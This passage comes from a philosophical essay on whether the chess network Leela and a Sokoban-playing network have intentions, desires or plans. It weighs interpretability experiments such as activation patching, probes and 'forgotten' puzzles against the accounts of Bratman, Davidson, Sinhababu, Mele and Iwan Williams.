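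The effects depended heavily on the type of line. They were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to another square, as in the knight example, and weakest when the player recaptured on the opponent's square. The same ordering appeared for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh, so the network may reuse one mechanism at different points in a line. But Cruz could not rule out that this mechanism is a sophisticated kind of pattern matching.

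To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each first move also had to lead to a predictable reply and a predictable third move. Cruz excluded checkmates, which the network seems to process differently. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

We can call the two lines A and B. Patching the destination of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa, as expected, since that square directly affects B's score. More interestingly, patching the destination of B's *third* move often had the same effect. The network's support for each first move therefore seems to depend partly on a later move in its line.

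This is some evidence that the lines have strengths that help decide which one wins, as competing desires do. But the probabilities in the policy have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens B automatically helps A. In the Sokoban network, rival routes suppress each other, but Cruz's results don't show this in Leela. The layer-12 head appeared to process the two lines independently. The effects were also small, and the published groups had 36 to 111 puzzles each.

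### Lines that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation but doesn't play it. To read the policy at an intermediate layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and computed the policy output from what remained. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

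In one forgotten puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen forces mate in two. The network ends up rating a quiet queen move to c8 higher, although its own value output for the resulting position is a 0.3 per cent chance of winning.

| Policy read after | Queen takes on f1 (%) | Queen to c8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59.3 | 0.04 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 0.06 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 0.07 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
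| Final layer | 5.8 | 37.0 |

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. In each puzzle, the network gave the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves were on the board, so it could follow the winning line if something else started it.

They then repeated the earlier experiments. By their measure, patching showed look-ahead in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. So the network usually represents the winning line even when it plays something else.

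How often look-ahead produces the intermediate solution is less certain. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Zeroing the layer-12 head's weight from the third move's destination to the first's displaced the correct move in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent for zeroing the head's other weights. Also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised the 29.9 per cent to 44.4 per cent. These figures are minimums because information can travel by other paths, but simpler rules of thumb may have found the correct move in some of the remaining puzzles.

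The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a general preference for safe play, which usually helps but overrides the correct move in these unusual positions. To test this, they changed the activations at layer 13 so that the policy gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change alone, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

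The change did more than recover solutions that the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it used to get right. A preference for safety is therefore a plausible cause of much of the forgetting, but the experiment doesn't isolate the step that rejects a finished solution. Sandmann and colleagues say they have not worked out how the network implements the preference.

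### What could White intend?

The knight example shows why a represented line need not be a single attitude. A human player who sees the whole line could have different attitudes to its parts:

| Part of the line | Could White intend it? | Does White expect it? | Does White value it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's knight goes to g6 | Yes, as the present move | Yes | As a means |
| Black's pawn takes the knight | No, but White can intend to force it | Yes, as the only reply | As a means |
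| White's rook goes to h4 | Yes, for when the pawn has taken | Yes | As a means |
| Black is checkmated | Yes, as the aim of the plan | Yes | Yes, as the end |

The second row makes it hard to call the whole line an intention. White can expect Black to take the knight, but the capture is Black's action, and people mostly intend only their own actions. A feature that represented the whole line would therefore be at least partly a forecast.

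The best reply is that plans usually include events the planner only expects. Bratman's traveller plans his trip to the airport around a flight that someone else will pilot. Similarly, White can intend to move the knight and then the rook while taking Black's capture for granted. White can also intend to *make* Black capture, much as a host who can't intend her guests' departure can intend to get them to leave by turning off the music.

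Some of the evidence fits this division between planning one's own moves and forecasting the opponent's. Cruz could often use probes to decode the opponent's moves from the network's activations. But when the opponent's reply went to a different square from the other moves, patching that square had no significant direct effect on the first move in any group of puzzles. So the network has information about both players' moves, but only its own side's later moves clearly affect what it plays.

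However, the difference may come from the test. Jenner and colleagues point out that the opponent's replies in their puzzles were usually obvious, and that losing information about the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. If the network lost the information that the pawn would take the knight, for instance, moving the knight to g6 might look even safer. A fairer test would use positions where the first move works only because of a particular reply, and check whether removing information about that reply makes the network abandon the move.

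The influence of White's own later move is also ambiguous. If White had already settled on mating with the rook, White might look for a way to make the mate possible and find the knight sacrifice. But an undecided player could also reason that the sacrifice is good because it allows the mate. Information about the rook move would affect the choice of the knight move in both cases, so zeroing the weight that carries this information from h4 to g6 does not show whether the rook move is intended or only counts in favour of the sacrifice.

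### Where does the network value the win?

The last row of the table concerns White's end, which is to win. In Leela, as in the Sokoban network, scoring an outcome is different from desiring it, so the value output does not by itself show that the network values winning.

In the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave an average win probability of 21.6 per cent before the first move. When the network received the position after the correct move, the average rose to 75.6 per cent. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value output rated that position above the one after the network's own choice. But the policy doesn't use these ratings to choose a move, because the network has not yet received the resulting positions.

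The low figure before the move seems to reflect the network's own likely mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value output over the positions after every legal move, weighting each position by the policy's probability for the move. This gave a win probability of 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6. The policy gave the correct move an average probability of only 16.9 per cent, so the position after it had little weight in the average. The value output therefore partly predicts how the network will play.

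In the full engine, the value output does influence the choice. At each step of its search, Leela explores the move with the highest total of

*average value so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)*

where *c* is a number that grows slowly as the search goes on. A move with a low policy probability usually has to wait, but if the positions after it turn out well, its average value rises and the search returns to it. Given enough search, the engine recovers the forgotten puzzles. On the action-based theory of desire, the full engine is therefore a better candidate for wanting to win than the policy network alone.

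The policy's training supports the same conclusion. The Leela team trained it to match how often a search had visited each move, which is close to imitation. On Butlin's account, a network that learned purely by imitation would not have a goal of its own, although the larger system of self-play and search might.

### A line that loses

The forgotten puzzles also count against treating the look-ahead as an intention. The network represents the winning line in much the same way whether or not it plays that line, so representing a line is not enough to determine what the network does. A line that it represents and then rejects looks more like an option it considered.

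One might reply that people also abandon intentions at the last moment. A swimmer who has resolved to dive may lose her nerve at the edge of the board, and this doesn't show that she never intended to dive. Perhaps the network likewise settles on the queen capture by layer 12, and its preference for safety then overrides the decision.

The comparison works only if the line functioned as an intention before it was overridden. The swimmer had stopped deliberating and climbed the ladder, but the network can't stop at layer 12, because the remaining layers run in every position. The figure of 88.3 per cent is what the policy would be if those layers added nothing, so it doesn't record a choice that the network made and then reversed.

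The rejected line is a better match for an outweighed desire. In the queen example, the capture keeps a probability of 5.8 per cent, and zeroing the weight that carries information back from the third move cuts this to 1.0 per cent. The line therefore still supports the capture after another move has become more probable. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the preference for safety, the rejected move often became the top choice. This resembles the café customer's desire for coffee, which she would have acted on if she had cared a little less about sleeping well. But a move, like a Sokoban route, is only a means to an end, so this support could be at most an instrumental desire. It also disappears once the network has finished its calculation.

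It is also debatable whether the network itself settles on a move. In another forgotten puzzle, the final policy gave 36.12 per cent to a pawn move and 35.99 per cent to the winning queen sacrifice. A program that always plays the top move would push the pawn, while one that chose at random according to the probabilities would play the two moves about equally often. In such a case, the program's rule for choosing a move settles which one is played, not the network's look-ahead. In the full engine, even the top move is only a candidate for the search to consider. A functionalist could reasonably say that the same policy output is part of a decision in a program that plays directly from it and part of deliberation in the full engine.

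### Planning without memory

Unlike the Sokoban network, which stores parts of its routes from one move to the next, Leela's network keeps nothing between moves. After White's knight reaches g6 and Black's pawn takes it, the network receives the new position and has to find the rook move again, so it can't have kept an intention to play that move.

The network usually finds the rook move. In each of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, Leela gave every later move for its side a probability of at least 50 per cent when it reached that position. But FAR.AI's Sokoban network was also predictable, even though it had no memory. If a slightly better move appeared, nothing left over from the earlier calculation would make the retrained Leela network keep to its old line.

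Traces of a plan need not preserve a commitment to it. A defender of intention could say that the board serves as a memory, since White's missing knight and Black's displaced pawn are traces of the plan, and the original network also receives the seven previous positions. But consider a man with no memory who finds a packed suitcase and a plane ticket by his door. He may leave for the airport, and his earlier plan will have influenced him, but he still has to decide again whether to go.

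The earlier positions could matter more if they made the original network favour a line it had already begun. Researchers could test this by giving the network the same current position with two different histories, one in which its side spent several moves preparing an attack and one in which it reached the position by accident. If the network continued the attack more often after the first history, even when another move was slightly better, it would show some of the persistence of an intention. Jenner and colleagues found that changing the history usually had little effect on the policy but sometimes had a large one, for reasons they could not identify. The retrained network does not use the history and plays just as well, so any such persistence is not important to the original network's strength.

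Lack of memory doesn't rule out an intention for the present move. A man who raises his arm to hail a cab does so intentionally, even if he hadn't planned to a moment earlier. Leela's knight move could likewise be intentional without any plan that lasts until the rook's turn. The patching experiments even suggest a sense in which the network plays such a move *in order to* make a later one, because it favors the first move much less when researchers disturb the information about the third.

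However, an intention of this kind would do much less than the intentions Bratman describes. It could control the present move, but would not last long enough to resist reconsideration or guide later planning. The older approach explains action with only a desire and a belief. On that approach, a preference for winning positions and information that the knight move leads to mate might be enough to explain Leela's move, without a further state that settles which move to play.

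## Could an intention be nothing more than a strong desire and a belief?

A preference for winning and some information about the knight move may be enough to explain what Leela plays. Some philosophers think that desires and beliefs are enough for every intention. If they are right, an intention is just a desire in suitable circumstances, much as a widow is a woman whose spouse has died. A plan feature could then realize both, because it could realize an intention by realizing a desire or part of one.

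Functionalism already allows one state to play both roles. The reductive view goes further, because it leaves intentions no role of their own. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who acts for a reason wants something and believes that her action will help bring it about.
2. This desire and belief cause the action.
3. Someone who intends to act later has a desire and belief of the same kind, ready to cause the action when the time comes.
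4. A desire and belief that are ready in this way explain everything that intentions do, such as guiding action and keeping out rivals.
5. A theory should not include an extra kind of mental state that explains nothing further.

Most of the dispute is about whether desires and beliefs really can explain everything that intentions do.

### From Davidson to Sinhababu

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), that a person's reason for acting is a desire together with a belief that the action will satisfy it. If a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, his reason is that desire and his belief that flipping the switch will turn it on. Davidson argues that the reason must also cause the action, because a person can have one reason for doing something and do it for another. For example, a driver who has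 reason to signal may raise his arm only to stretch.

Davidson first thought that the phrase "the intention with which he flipped the switch" only redescribes the action in terms of its reason and does not name a state of mind. But people can also intend to do something they have not begun, and then there is no action to redescribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reviewer who has yet to open the book. Davidson later wrote that he had been wrong to expect this kind of intention to be simple to explain.

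*Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen, 2019) surveys attempts to fill the gap. In 1973, Robert Audi proposed that a person intends to do something if he wants to do it, believes he probably will, and has no incompatible want that is at least as strong. Wayne Davis objected that the desire and the belief might have nothing to do with each other. Suppose someone pushes John out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he lands, and he wants to, because his enemy is fishing there. He meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to scare the fish.

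On Michael Ridge's 1998 account, a person intends to do something when she wants to do it, does not believe that it is beyond her control, wants nothing incompatible with it as much, and wants not to deliberate about it any more unless new information turns up. Ridge added the last condition to capture what Bratman means by settling a question.

Sinhababu does without this extra desire. On his account, the café customer intends to have tea if:

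- she desires tea;
- she believes that the waiter will come, and that asking him then will make her more likely to get it;
- if she believed that the waiter had come, this desire and belief would make her start asking, without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire itself, and the other conditions describe the circumstances that make the desire an intention. The customer can intend to do something without expecting to succeed. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends to score, although he knows such shots rarely go in.

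Sinhababu holds that any creature with this arrangement of desire and belief has an intention, but that only human intentions must consist of this arrangement. He expressly allows that artificial intelligences could have intentions made of something else. On his view, researchers who found such a desire and belief in a game-playing network would have found an intention, but the network could still have intentions if they found neither.

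### Two roads to San Francisco

Bratman's best-known argument against reduction concerns a driver who can reach San Francisco by Route 101 or Route 280 and has equally good reasons for each. Sinhababu holds that the motivational force behind an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of satisfying it. If both roads raise her chance of reaching the city equally, the force is the same for each. Her desire to take one road is then no stronger than her desire to take the other, so on Audi's and Ridge's conditions she doesn't intend to take either. But people in this position do choose, and once they have chosen, they have an intention.

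The choice also matters later. Suppose she decides on Route 101, which means turning off at Page Mill Road. When she gets there, her reasons for the two roads are still equal. If only those reasons counted, she could just as well carry on to Route 280. Bratman thinks carrying on would be irrational, simply because she has already decided.

Tolvanen suggests that Sinhababu could reply that the driver, in choosing, forms a further desire to take Route 101. If this desire has a strength of 1 and taking the road is certain to satisfy it, her motivation to take Route 101 rises to 10. The new desire could come from something as trivial as her being more attuned to things on the side of her dominant hand. Bratman cannot demand a better explanation, since he accepts that a shopper's choice between boxes of Cheerios may have only a neurophysiological explanation.

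This explains the turn at Page Mill Road, but the new desire is strange. It appears when she decides, has no reason behind it except the decision, and presumably disappears when she arrives. It may just be an intention under another name. One test is whether it behaves like other desires when she reconsiders. Suppose Route 101 turns out to have a small toll. If she now wants that road more, she should sometimes be willing to pay the toll even after comparing the roads again. If she has only settled on it, she might pay because she doesn't bother to reconsider, but she would take the free road if she did.

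### Strong desires that settle nothing

Alfred Mele argues that a person can want most to do something without having settled on doing it. In one case Tolvanen discusses, Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party later that day more than he wants anything incompatible with that. He believes that humiliating Carl would be wrong and decides to resist the desire. But he has resisted such desires only a quarter of the time, so he expects to give in. By Audi's conditions, Alan intends to humiliate Carl, even though he has just decided not to.

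Ridge accepts that Alan intends to humiliate Carl, and says that Alan also has an opposing attitude towards his own desire. He adds that if Alan did humiliate Carl, nobody would believe that he hadn't intended to. Tolvanen points out that this is irrelevant, because Mele's claim is about what Alan intends well before he meets Carl. Alan could form the intention later, at the party.

Reductionists have a better reply to another of Mele's cases. A mother with a fear of open places wants to miss her son's wedding more than she wants to attend it, and expects to miss it. But she is getting professional help and has not settled on staying away. Tolvanen suggests that she most wants to attend without the fear, which would explain why she is getting help and refuses to settle on staying away.

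The same reply works less well for Alan. Mele grants that Alan wants to try to master his desire to humiliate Carl more than he wants not to try. But Alan can try, fail, and humiliate Carl anyway, so the desire to try does not compete directly with the desire to humiliate him. Sinhababu might avoid the problem by counting the desire to humiliate Carl as an intention only if it would lead Alan straight to the insult when he thought the moment had come. Alan would then not yet intend the insult if he first had to argue himself out of his decision. But if the insult would just slip out, the account implies that he intended it all along, which seems wrong.

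Mele also describes people who have settled on doing something without being most strongly moved to do it. In one example, a man in a burning house intends to jump and is shocked to find that he can't bring himself to. Tolvanen answers that if the fear surprises him, it was probably not among his motives when he formed the intention. His strongest desire may have been to jump until he got to the window.

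### Why people stop deliberating

A man might want to go to the library at noon more than anything else and still keep wondering whether to go to a concert. Bratman says that if he intended to go to the library, he would tend to stop wondering. Ridge tries to explain this with a desire not to deliberate. Sinhababu objects that people's desires direct their attention to whatever might satisfy or frustrate them, so this desire would make the man watch his own thoughts for signs of deliberation. Most people stop deliberating without any such effort. Someone with time to spare also may not mind thinking further about something she already intends to do.

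Sinhababu sees no special need to explain why people leave their intentions alone, since they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He does think we need to explain why one intention rules out conflicting ones, and he does so by appealing to people's beliefs about what they will do. If Mike believes at eight in the morning that he will go to the library at noon, he won't plan to be somewhere else then, even if he doesn't want to go at the moment. Similarly, he can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes he won't be Pope.

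When these beliefs are easy to change, so are the intentions. For example, Tanya leaves her table for the bar intending to order vodka, switches to tequila, and may switch back several times on the way. Sinhababu also thinks that vivid experiences can strengthen a desire enough to overturn an intention without any new information. In one case, Susie intends to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead, but changes her mind when she sees him.

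These cases explain why people abandon intentions better than they explain why people keep them. The theatre-goer in Bratman's example would choose the concert if she compared the two again, but she reasonably goes into the theatre without doing so. Sinhababu could say that a desire has no motivational force until a person combines it with a belief about how to satisfy it. She still likes piano music, but this desire doesn't motivate her while she isn't considering the concert. That is a good answer, but it concedes much of Bratman's view. She keeps to her plan because she doesn't reconsider it, and she need not want to see the play more than she wants to hear the concert.

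### The level with two equal routes

The Sokoban level with two equally long routes closely parallels Bratman's example of the two roads. Once the network selects the route that begins with "down", that route controls the next push, and the equally good route that begins with "right" no longer can. Bratman's argument requires this kind of difference, in which one of two equally good options gains a causal role that the other loses.

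A reductionist can describe the same events in terms of desire. The network has no intention while it desires two pushes about equally, and it acquires one when its desire to push down becomes the strongest. Its slight built-in bias towards "down" plays the same role as the driver's dominant hand. On this account, the only change is that one desire has grown and another has shrunk.

How the network removes the losing route is harder to fit into Sinhababu's version of this account. He explains exclusion by beliefs about future actions, but in the network one channel inhibits the other directly. No separate belief about what the network will do seems to come in between, unless the path channel is itself that belief, as it might be on Setiya's view.

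Taufeeque and colleagues say that the inhibition approximates an argmax, an operation that picks out the largest of several numbers. To the extent that it does, the winning activation records which push was strongest but not by how much. Myles Brand, another opponent of reduction, argued that desires and beliefs come in degrees while intentions do not, so no combination of desires and beliefs could be an intention. The argmax seems to turn something graded into something close to all-or-nothing. Reductionists can accept this, since a desire could also rise to its maximum strength and stay there.

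### Measuring the difference

The toll on Route 101 suggests a way to tell these descriptions apart. Researchers could reopen the competition after one route has won, and see whether the winner has kept any advantage:

1. Let "down" win on the level with two equal routes.
2. Hold the board still and switch off the inhibition between the "down" and "right" channels for several ticks, so that the losing route can form again.
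3. Run a second copy of the network on the same board, with the inhibition off from the start, until its activations stop changing.
4. Compare the lead of "down" in the two copies. Then switch the inhibition back on in both, and measure how much extra activation "right" needs in order to win.

If "down" has a larger lead in the copy where it won earlier, and "right" needs a larger boost to overtake it there, then winning strengthened "down" in a way that persists when the two compete again. That would support the reductionist's description. If the two copies behave alike, the earlier win had no lasting effect once "right" could compete again, and the network would resemble a driver who had settled on a road without coming to want it more. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison after different numbers of ticks, because activation left over from the first competition could look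 like a stronger preference until it faded.

No published experiment on the Sokoban network seems to have done this. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the inhibition, but they do not report restoring a rival after it had lost. Their interventions on the path channels often changed the next move, but altering the state should change what the network does whether the state is an intention or a desire.

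Even a result in Bratman's favour would not refute reduction in general. A reductionist could drop Sinhababu's explanation of exclusion and say that, in this network, strong desires suppress weak ones directly. The result would show that the winning route has its hold because its rival is absent, but philosophers could still disagree about whether to call such a desire an intention.

### Intending without wanting

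If an agent could intend to act without any desire to, intentions could not consist of desires. Brand thought that people do this when they act from duty, under coercion or by compulsion. For example, a soldier may intend to stand guard all night but want only to go to bed.

Tolvanen replies that the soldier could want to stand guard as a means to doing his duty. Davidson suggests using "wanting" even more broadly, as a general term for every pro-attitude. The consensus that people want to do whatever they intend to do relies on this broad sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, someone who acts reluctantly from duty has "volition" but no "appetite" for the action.

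The wide sense of "desire" makes the reductive view easier to defend but less interesting. Ridge counts a person as desiring something if she is disposed to do whatever she believes necessary for it, or would take pleasure in coming to believe that it was so. Tolvanen objects that if desires are only dispositions, an account of intentions as collections of dispositions is not especially reductive. Bratman also describes intentions in terms of dispositions. In the Sokoban network, any feature that reliably moved a box along a route might count as a desire in this wide sense, so calling it one would tell us little.

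A richer notion of desire would explain more, but the network may not have desires of that kind. Sinhababu's explanations depend on human desires directing attention and growing stronger with vivid images. Nobody has shown that the path channels do the same, so we can't assume his replies to Bratman apply to the network.

Researchers could look for an intention without a desire by writing a complete route into the network's memory that ends at an ordinary empty square. If the network pushed the box along this route and worked out the character's steps as usual, the route would be guiding action and further planning without serving any end the network is known to have. A reductionist might say that the researchers had given the network a new desire to have the box on that square. The researchers could test this by putting a wall across the route. If the network found another way to the square,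 it would be acting as if it wanted the box there, but if it gave up, the route had probably been only a plan. The network may well abandon such a route at once, as it abandoned the roundabout route that the FAR.AI group imposed on it for four steps.

### Wanting the end and wanting the means

The reductive view also needs an account of how wanting an end relates to wanting the means. Davidson gives the example of a man who pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn. Davidson doubts that any further step, logical or psychological, transfers the desire from the lawn to the weeding. Sinhababu accepts that the man has an instrumental desire to pull weeds, but thinks its force is probably just the force of the desire for the lawn. If so, adding the two desires together would count the same force twice.

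Brand uses the same relation to argue that intention can't be reduced to desire and belief. A person can want an end without wanting the means, as when someone wants healthy teeth but dreads the dentist. But Brand says that if she intends to have the treatment, she also intends the means, such as going to the surgery. Tolvanen adds an exception for people who don't yet know the means. Sinhababu would say that the patient's dread is a separate, opposing desire, and that she still has an instrumental desire to go, as strong as her desire for healthy teeth.

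The plan features in Sokoban represent pushes, which are means to an end. If these features are instrumental desires, their strength should depend on the end that the pushes serve. Researchers could test this by moving the target to another part of the board once the network has planned a complete route. An instrumental desire should fade as soon as the network registers the change, because the old route is no longer useful. If the feature kept guiding the box, it might be an intention that was slow to change, or a desire for the pushes themselves. Researchers could distinguish these by testing whether the network makes the same pushes on a new board where they serve no purpose.

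If a plan feature faded when a target moved, that would be only indirect evidence about a desire to fill the targets. It would show that something in the network supports routes to targets and stops supporting them when the target moves. A changed belief about where the targets are could explain this, even if the desire to fill them stayed the same. To realize the desire itself, a plan feature would have to stay active when the route changed and support whichever new pushes led to the target. The known path channels are poor candidates because they are tied to particular squares and directions.

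Some evidence also suggests that a path channel's strength does not come only from the end it serves. In the experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, a 13-square route beat a 7-square one. On Sinhababu's formula, the longer route should have had no more force than the shorter one, since neither the desire nor the chance of satisfying it was greater. A reductionist might compare the longer route's higher activation to a vivid image, which makes Susie want Robert more without making him any better for her. On that comparison, the network favoured the longer route because it represented that route more strongly, not because the route served its end better.

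## Is a game-playing network too simple to have intentions?

Even if an intention is more than a strong desire and a belief, the Sokoban and chess networks may be too simple to have one. They only play a game, whereas people's intentions usually have to fit in with work, friends and holidays. How much this matters depends on which properties of intentions require a life like that.

The philosopher Iwan Williams lists five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, and uses them to ask whether language models have any. He explains them in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*:

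1. Directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should match what is in the fridge. An intention to put beer there should change what is in the fridge.
2. Distant content. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties.
3. Abstract content. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job and when.
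4. Commitment. An intention settles which of several competing desires a person will act on, fits with her other intentions, and resists reconsideration.
5. A role in planning. An intention prompts a person to look for means and rules out plans that conflict with it.

Williams doesn't offer the list as a definition. Several of the properties come in degrees, and a state could have some without the others, so he suspects there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a system has intentions.

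In his paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams describes the result for language models as mixed. One of his examples comes from Anthropic researchers, who studied how the model Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" becomes active before the second line begins, and it influences both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Williams thinks the evidence for distant content, abstract content and planning is fairly strong, and the evidence for directive function more complicated. Commitment is the weakest point, because the model favours "rabbit" without ruling out other rhymes, such as "habit", whose features stay active and also influence the line.

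### The five properties in Sokoban and chess

Williams does not discuss the two games, so the verdicts below are inferences from the published experiments.

| Property | Box features in Sokoban | Look-ahead features in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Yes. Changing them changes the pushes, and training rewarded the results. | Partly. Changing them changes the policy, but some represent the opponent's moves. |
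| Distant content | Yes. Some represent pushes dozens of steps away. | Yes, over a short range. The third move is clear and the seventh faint. |
| Abstract content | Slightly. A push leaves the character's steps open, but specifies a square and a direction. | Slightly at most. The known features concern moves to particular squares. |
| Commitment | Partly. Nearby rivals drop out, but nobody has measured resistance to a better route. | Little sign of it. The network can represent a winning line and reject it, and it keeps nothing for the next move. |
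| Role in planning | Partly. A box's route guides the character's path and may limit the other boxes. | Weak. A later move supports the first, but the network has to find it again. |

The first row depends on what "function" means. In a weak sense, a state's function is whatever it causes in the system. In a stronger sense, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Williams points out that language models may lack directive functions in the stronger sense. Much of their training is predicting text that others wrote, so a feature that steers the model's own writing might be a side effect of a feature that helped it predict.

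This worry hardly applies to the Sokoban network, which chose its own moves in training and was rewarded for their results. Training probably kept the box features at least partly because they helped the network push boxes onto targets. Leela is closer to a language model, since its policy learned to match the choices of a search. Training could have kept a feature for a later rook move because it helped predict those choices. However, the network also guided the search, so its features somewhat influenced the games it learned from.

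Neither network's known features are very abstract. A dancer can intend something as specific as a push, so being specific doesn't disqualify any particular feature from being an intention. But people can intend things at many levels of detail, and the known features cover a far narrower range.

### Many projects, partial plans and norms

A follower of Bratman could object that such a checklist leaves out what intentions are for. People have many projects and limited time, so they settle some matters early, leave the details for later, and fit new plans around old ones. Their intentions are also subject to norms. Someone who intends to have lunch with a friend and to be on a plane at the same time has made a mistake and ought to change one of the plans. Williams describes this pressure as partly causal, in that people tend not to form inconsistent intentions *because* doing so would be irrational.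 A network that plays one game seems to have nothing to coordinate and to be subject to no such norms.

Requiring many projects is probably too strict. A toddler who goes into the next room for a ball has few projects, and most people would still say that she intends to fetch it. Sam Bennett, who interviews Williams on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, also suggests that some animals may have intentions only for the next few minutes. Adults may need intentions so much because they have projects to coordinate, but having an intention may not require coordinating projects.

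The point about norms is harder to answer, because a system can be consistent without treating inconsistency as a mistake. In an old railway signal box, metal bars lock the levers so that the signaller can't send two trains onto the same stretch of track. The bars keep the lever settings consistent without correcting anything. The competition between directions in the Sokoban network could work the same way.

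A functionalist could reply that answering to a norm is also a matter of causes and effects. A person who discovers that two of her plans conflict drops or changes one of them, usually the one that is easier to change. If a network did the same, it would meet at least part of the requirement in the objection, even if it had no idea of rationality. A network playing Sokoban has an opportunity to do this, because its plans for the four boxes can conflict.

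### Four boxes and four targets

Each target holds one box, so sending a box to one target limits the options for the others. Four boxes can fill four targets in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Once one box has its target, only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 remain, and the walls may rule out some of those. The boxes can also obstruct one another, for instance when one blocks a corridor that another still has to use.

The network does correct some conflicts. In the examples from Bush and colleagues where it first planned to send two boxes to the same target, it then found a different target for one of them. The conflict formed and then disappeared, which never happens with the locked levers. The network also changed the right plan, since the other box had no other target available.

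But these examples don't show that an intention for one box ruled out options for another. Someone who is still making up her mind also notices conflicts and removes them. Bratman's traveller, by contrast, has settled on his flight and discards the afternoon limousine without comparing the two trips as a whole. To filter options this way, the network would have to settle one box's route first and then fit the other box's route around it. The examples are equally consistent with the network working out both routes together.

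The known competition between directions doesn't seem to explain the correction either, because it takes place between different directions at the same square. Suppose one box is due to enter a target from the left and another from above. The first box's last push starts from the square to the left of the target, and the second's from the square above it, so the two pushes don't compete directly. Yet they conflict, because only one box can stay on the target. Two pushes from the same square do compete in the short-term channels, even if they are due at different times and are compatible. The mechanism therefore separates directions at a square, whether or not the plans conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues do not identify a mechanism that assigns boxes to different targets.

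Nobody has tested directly whether one box's route rules out another's. Researchers could build a level in which two boxes can each reach either of two targets, then write a complete route for the first box into the network's memory. The route would lead to the left target in half the trials and the right target in the other half, with the same board in both. If the second box's route led to whichever target the first route left free before either box had moved, one plan would be constraining another. If the second box's route changed only after the first box had moved, the network would be responding to the board.

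Even a positive result would leave the correction unreliable. In rare levels, the network alternates indefinitely between putting one box and then another on the same target. A person might make the same mistake, but she would probably notice after a few rounds that her plan was self-defeating. No known mechanism in the network detects that kind of failure.

### What the boxes leave out

The four boxes are also more like parts of one project than four separate projects. They all serve the network's only end, so it never has to give up one project for another, as a person does when she turns down a job to stay near her family. Levels with extra boxes and targets, which Bush and colleagues also tried, add more parts to that project but don't add a second one.

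The network's plans are partial in a limited sense. A box's route specifies each push but not the character's walk to each pushing position. A person's plan can leave more open. She can decide to spend a week in Italy in June and wait to choose the cities until May, when she knows more about trains and prices.

A Sokoban counterpart would be a feature representing that a certain box will go to a certain target, without specifying the route. It would become active before the network had found a route, guide the search for one, and stay active if a wall forced the network to find another. Researchers have not reported such a feature. Some of the plans that Bush and colleagues read from the network are missing an arrow, but these are still detailed plans rather than abstract ones.

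### Can a feature be matched to a mental state at all?

A deeper worry is that comparing features with a list, however good, can't settle the matter. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that different mental states can look alike until researchers observe the system's behaviour in varied settings. Their examples concern language models, but the argument is general.

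Belief differs from acceptance, Bratman's term for treating something as true for practical purposes. Suppose a host expects 25 guests but orders food for 30, because running out would be embarrassing. She accepts that 30 people will come without believing it. Her assumption guides her shopping and fits with her other plans, much as a belief would. Changing the stakes could reveal the difference. If leftover food became very expensive, she might plan for 26, although her evidence about the guests had not changed.

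Friedman and Duede also use an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense objects in the dark through electric fields. Researchers studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish catch prey that whole-body signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced narrower signals. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

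The box features raise the same problem, because commitment and repeated recalculation both fit a list that includes persistence. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Persistence on an unchanged board is not a severe test of commitment, because a network with no commitment would pass it too.

Friedman and Duede go too far if they mean that behaviour should always come first. FAR.AI's memoryless network shows that watching a network play is not enough to tell whether it is committed to a plan or recalculating it. A better test is to clear a copy's memory and see whether the copy switches to a better route sooner than the original. This test changes the network's internal state and observes its behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have value, and their argument supports combining these methods with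 behavioural tests.

### Fallback plans

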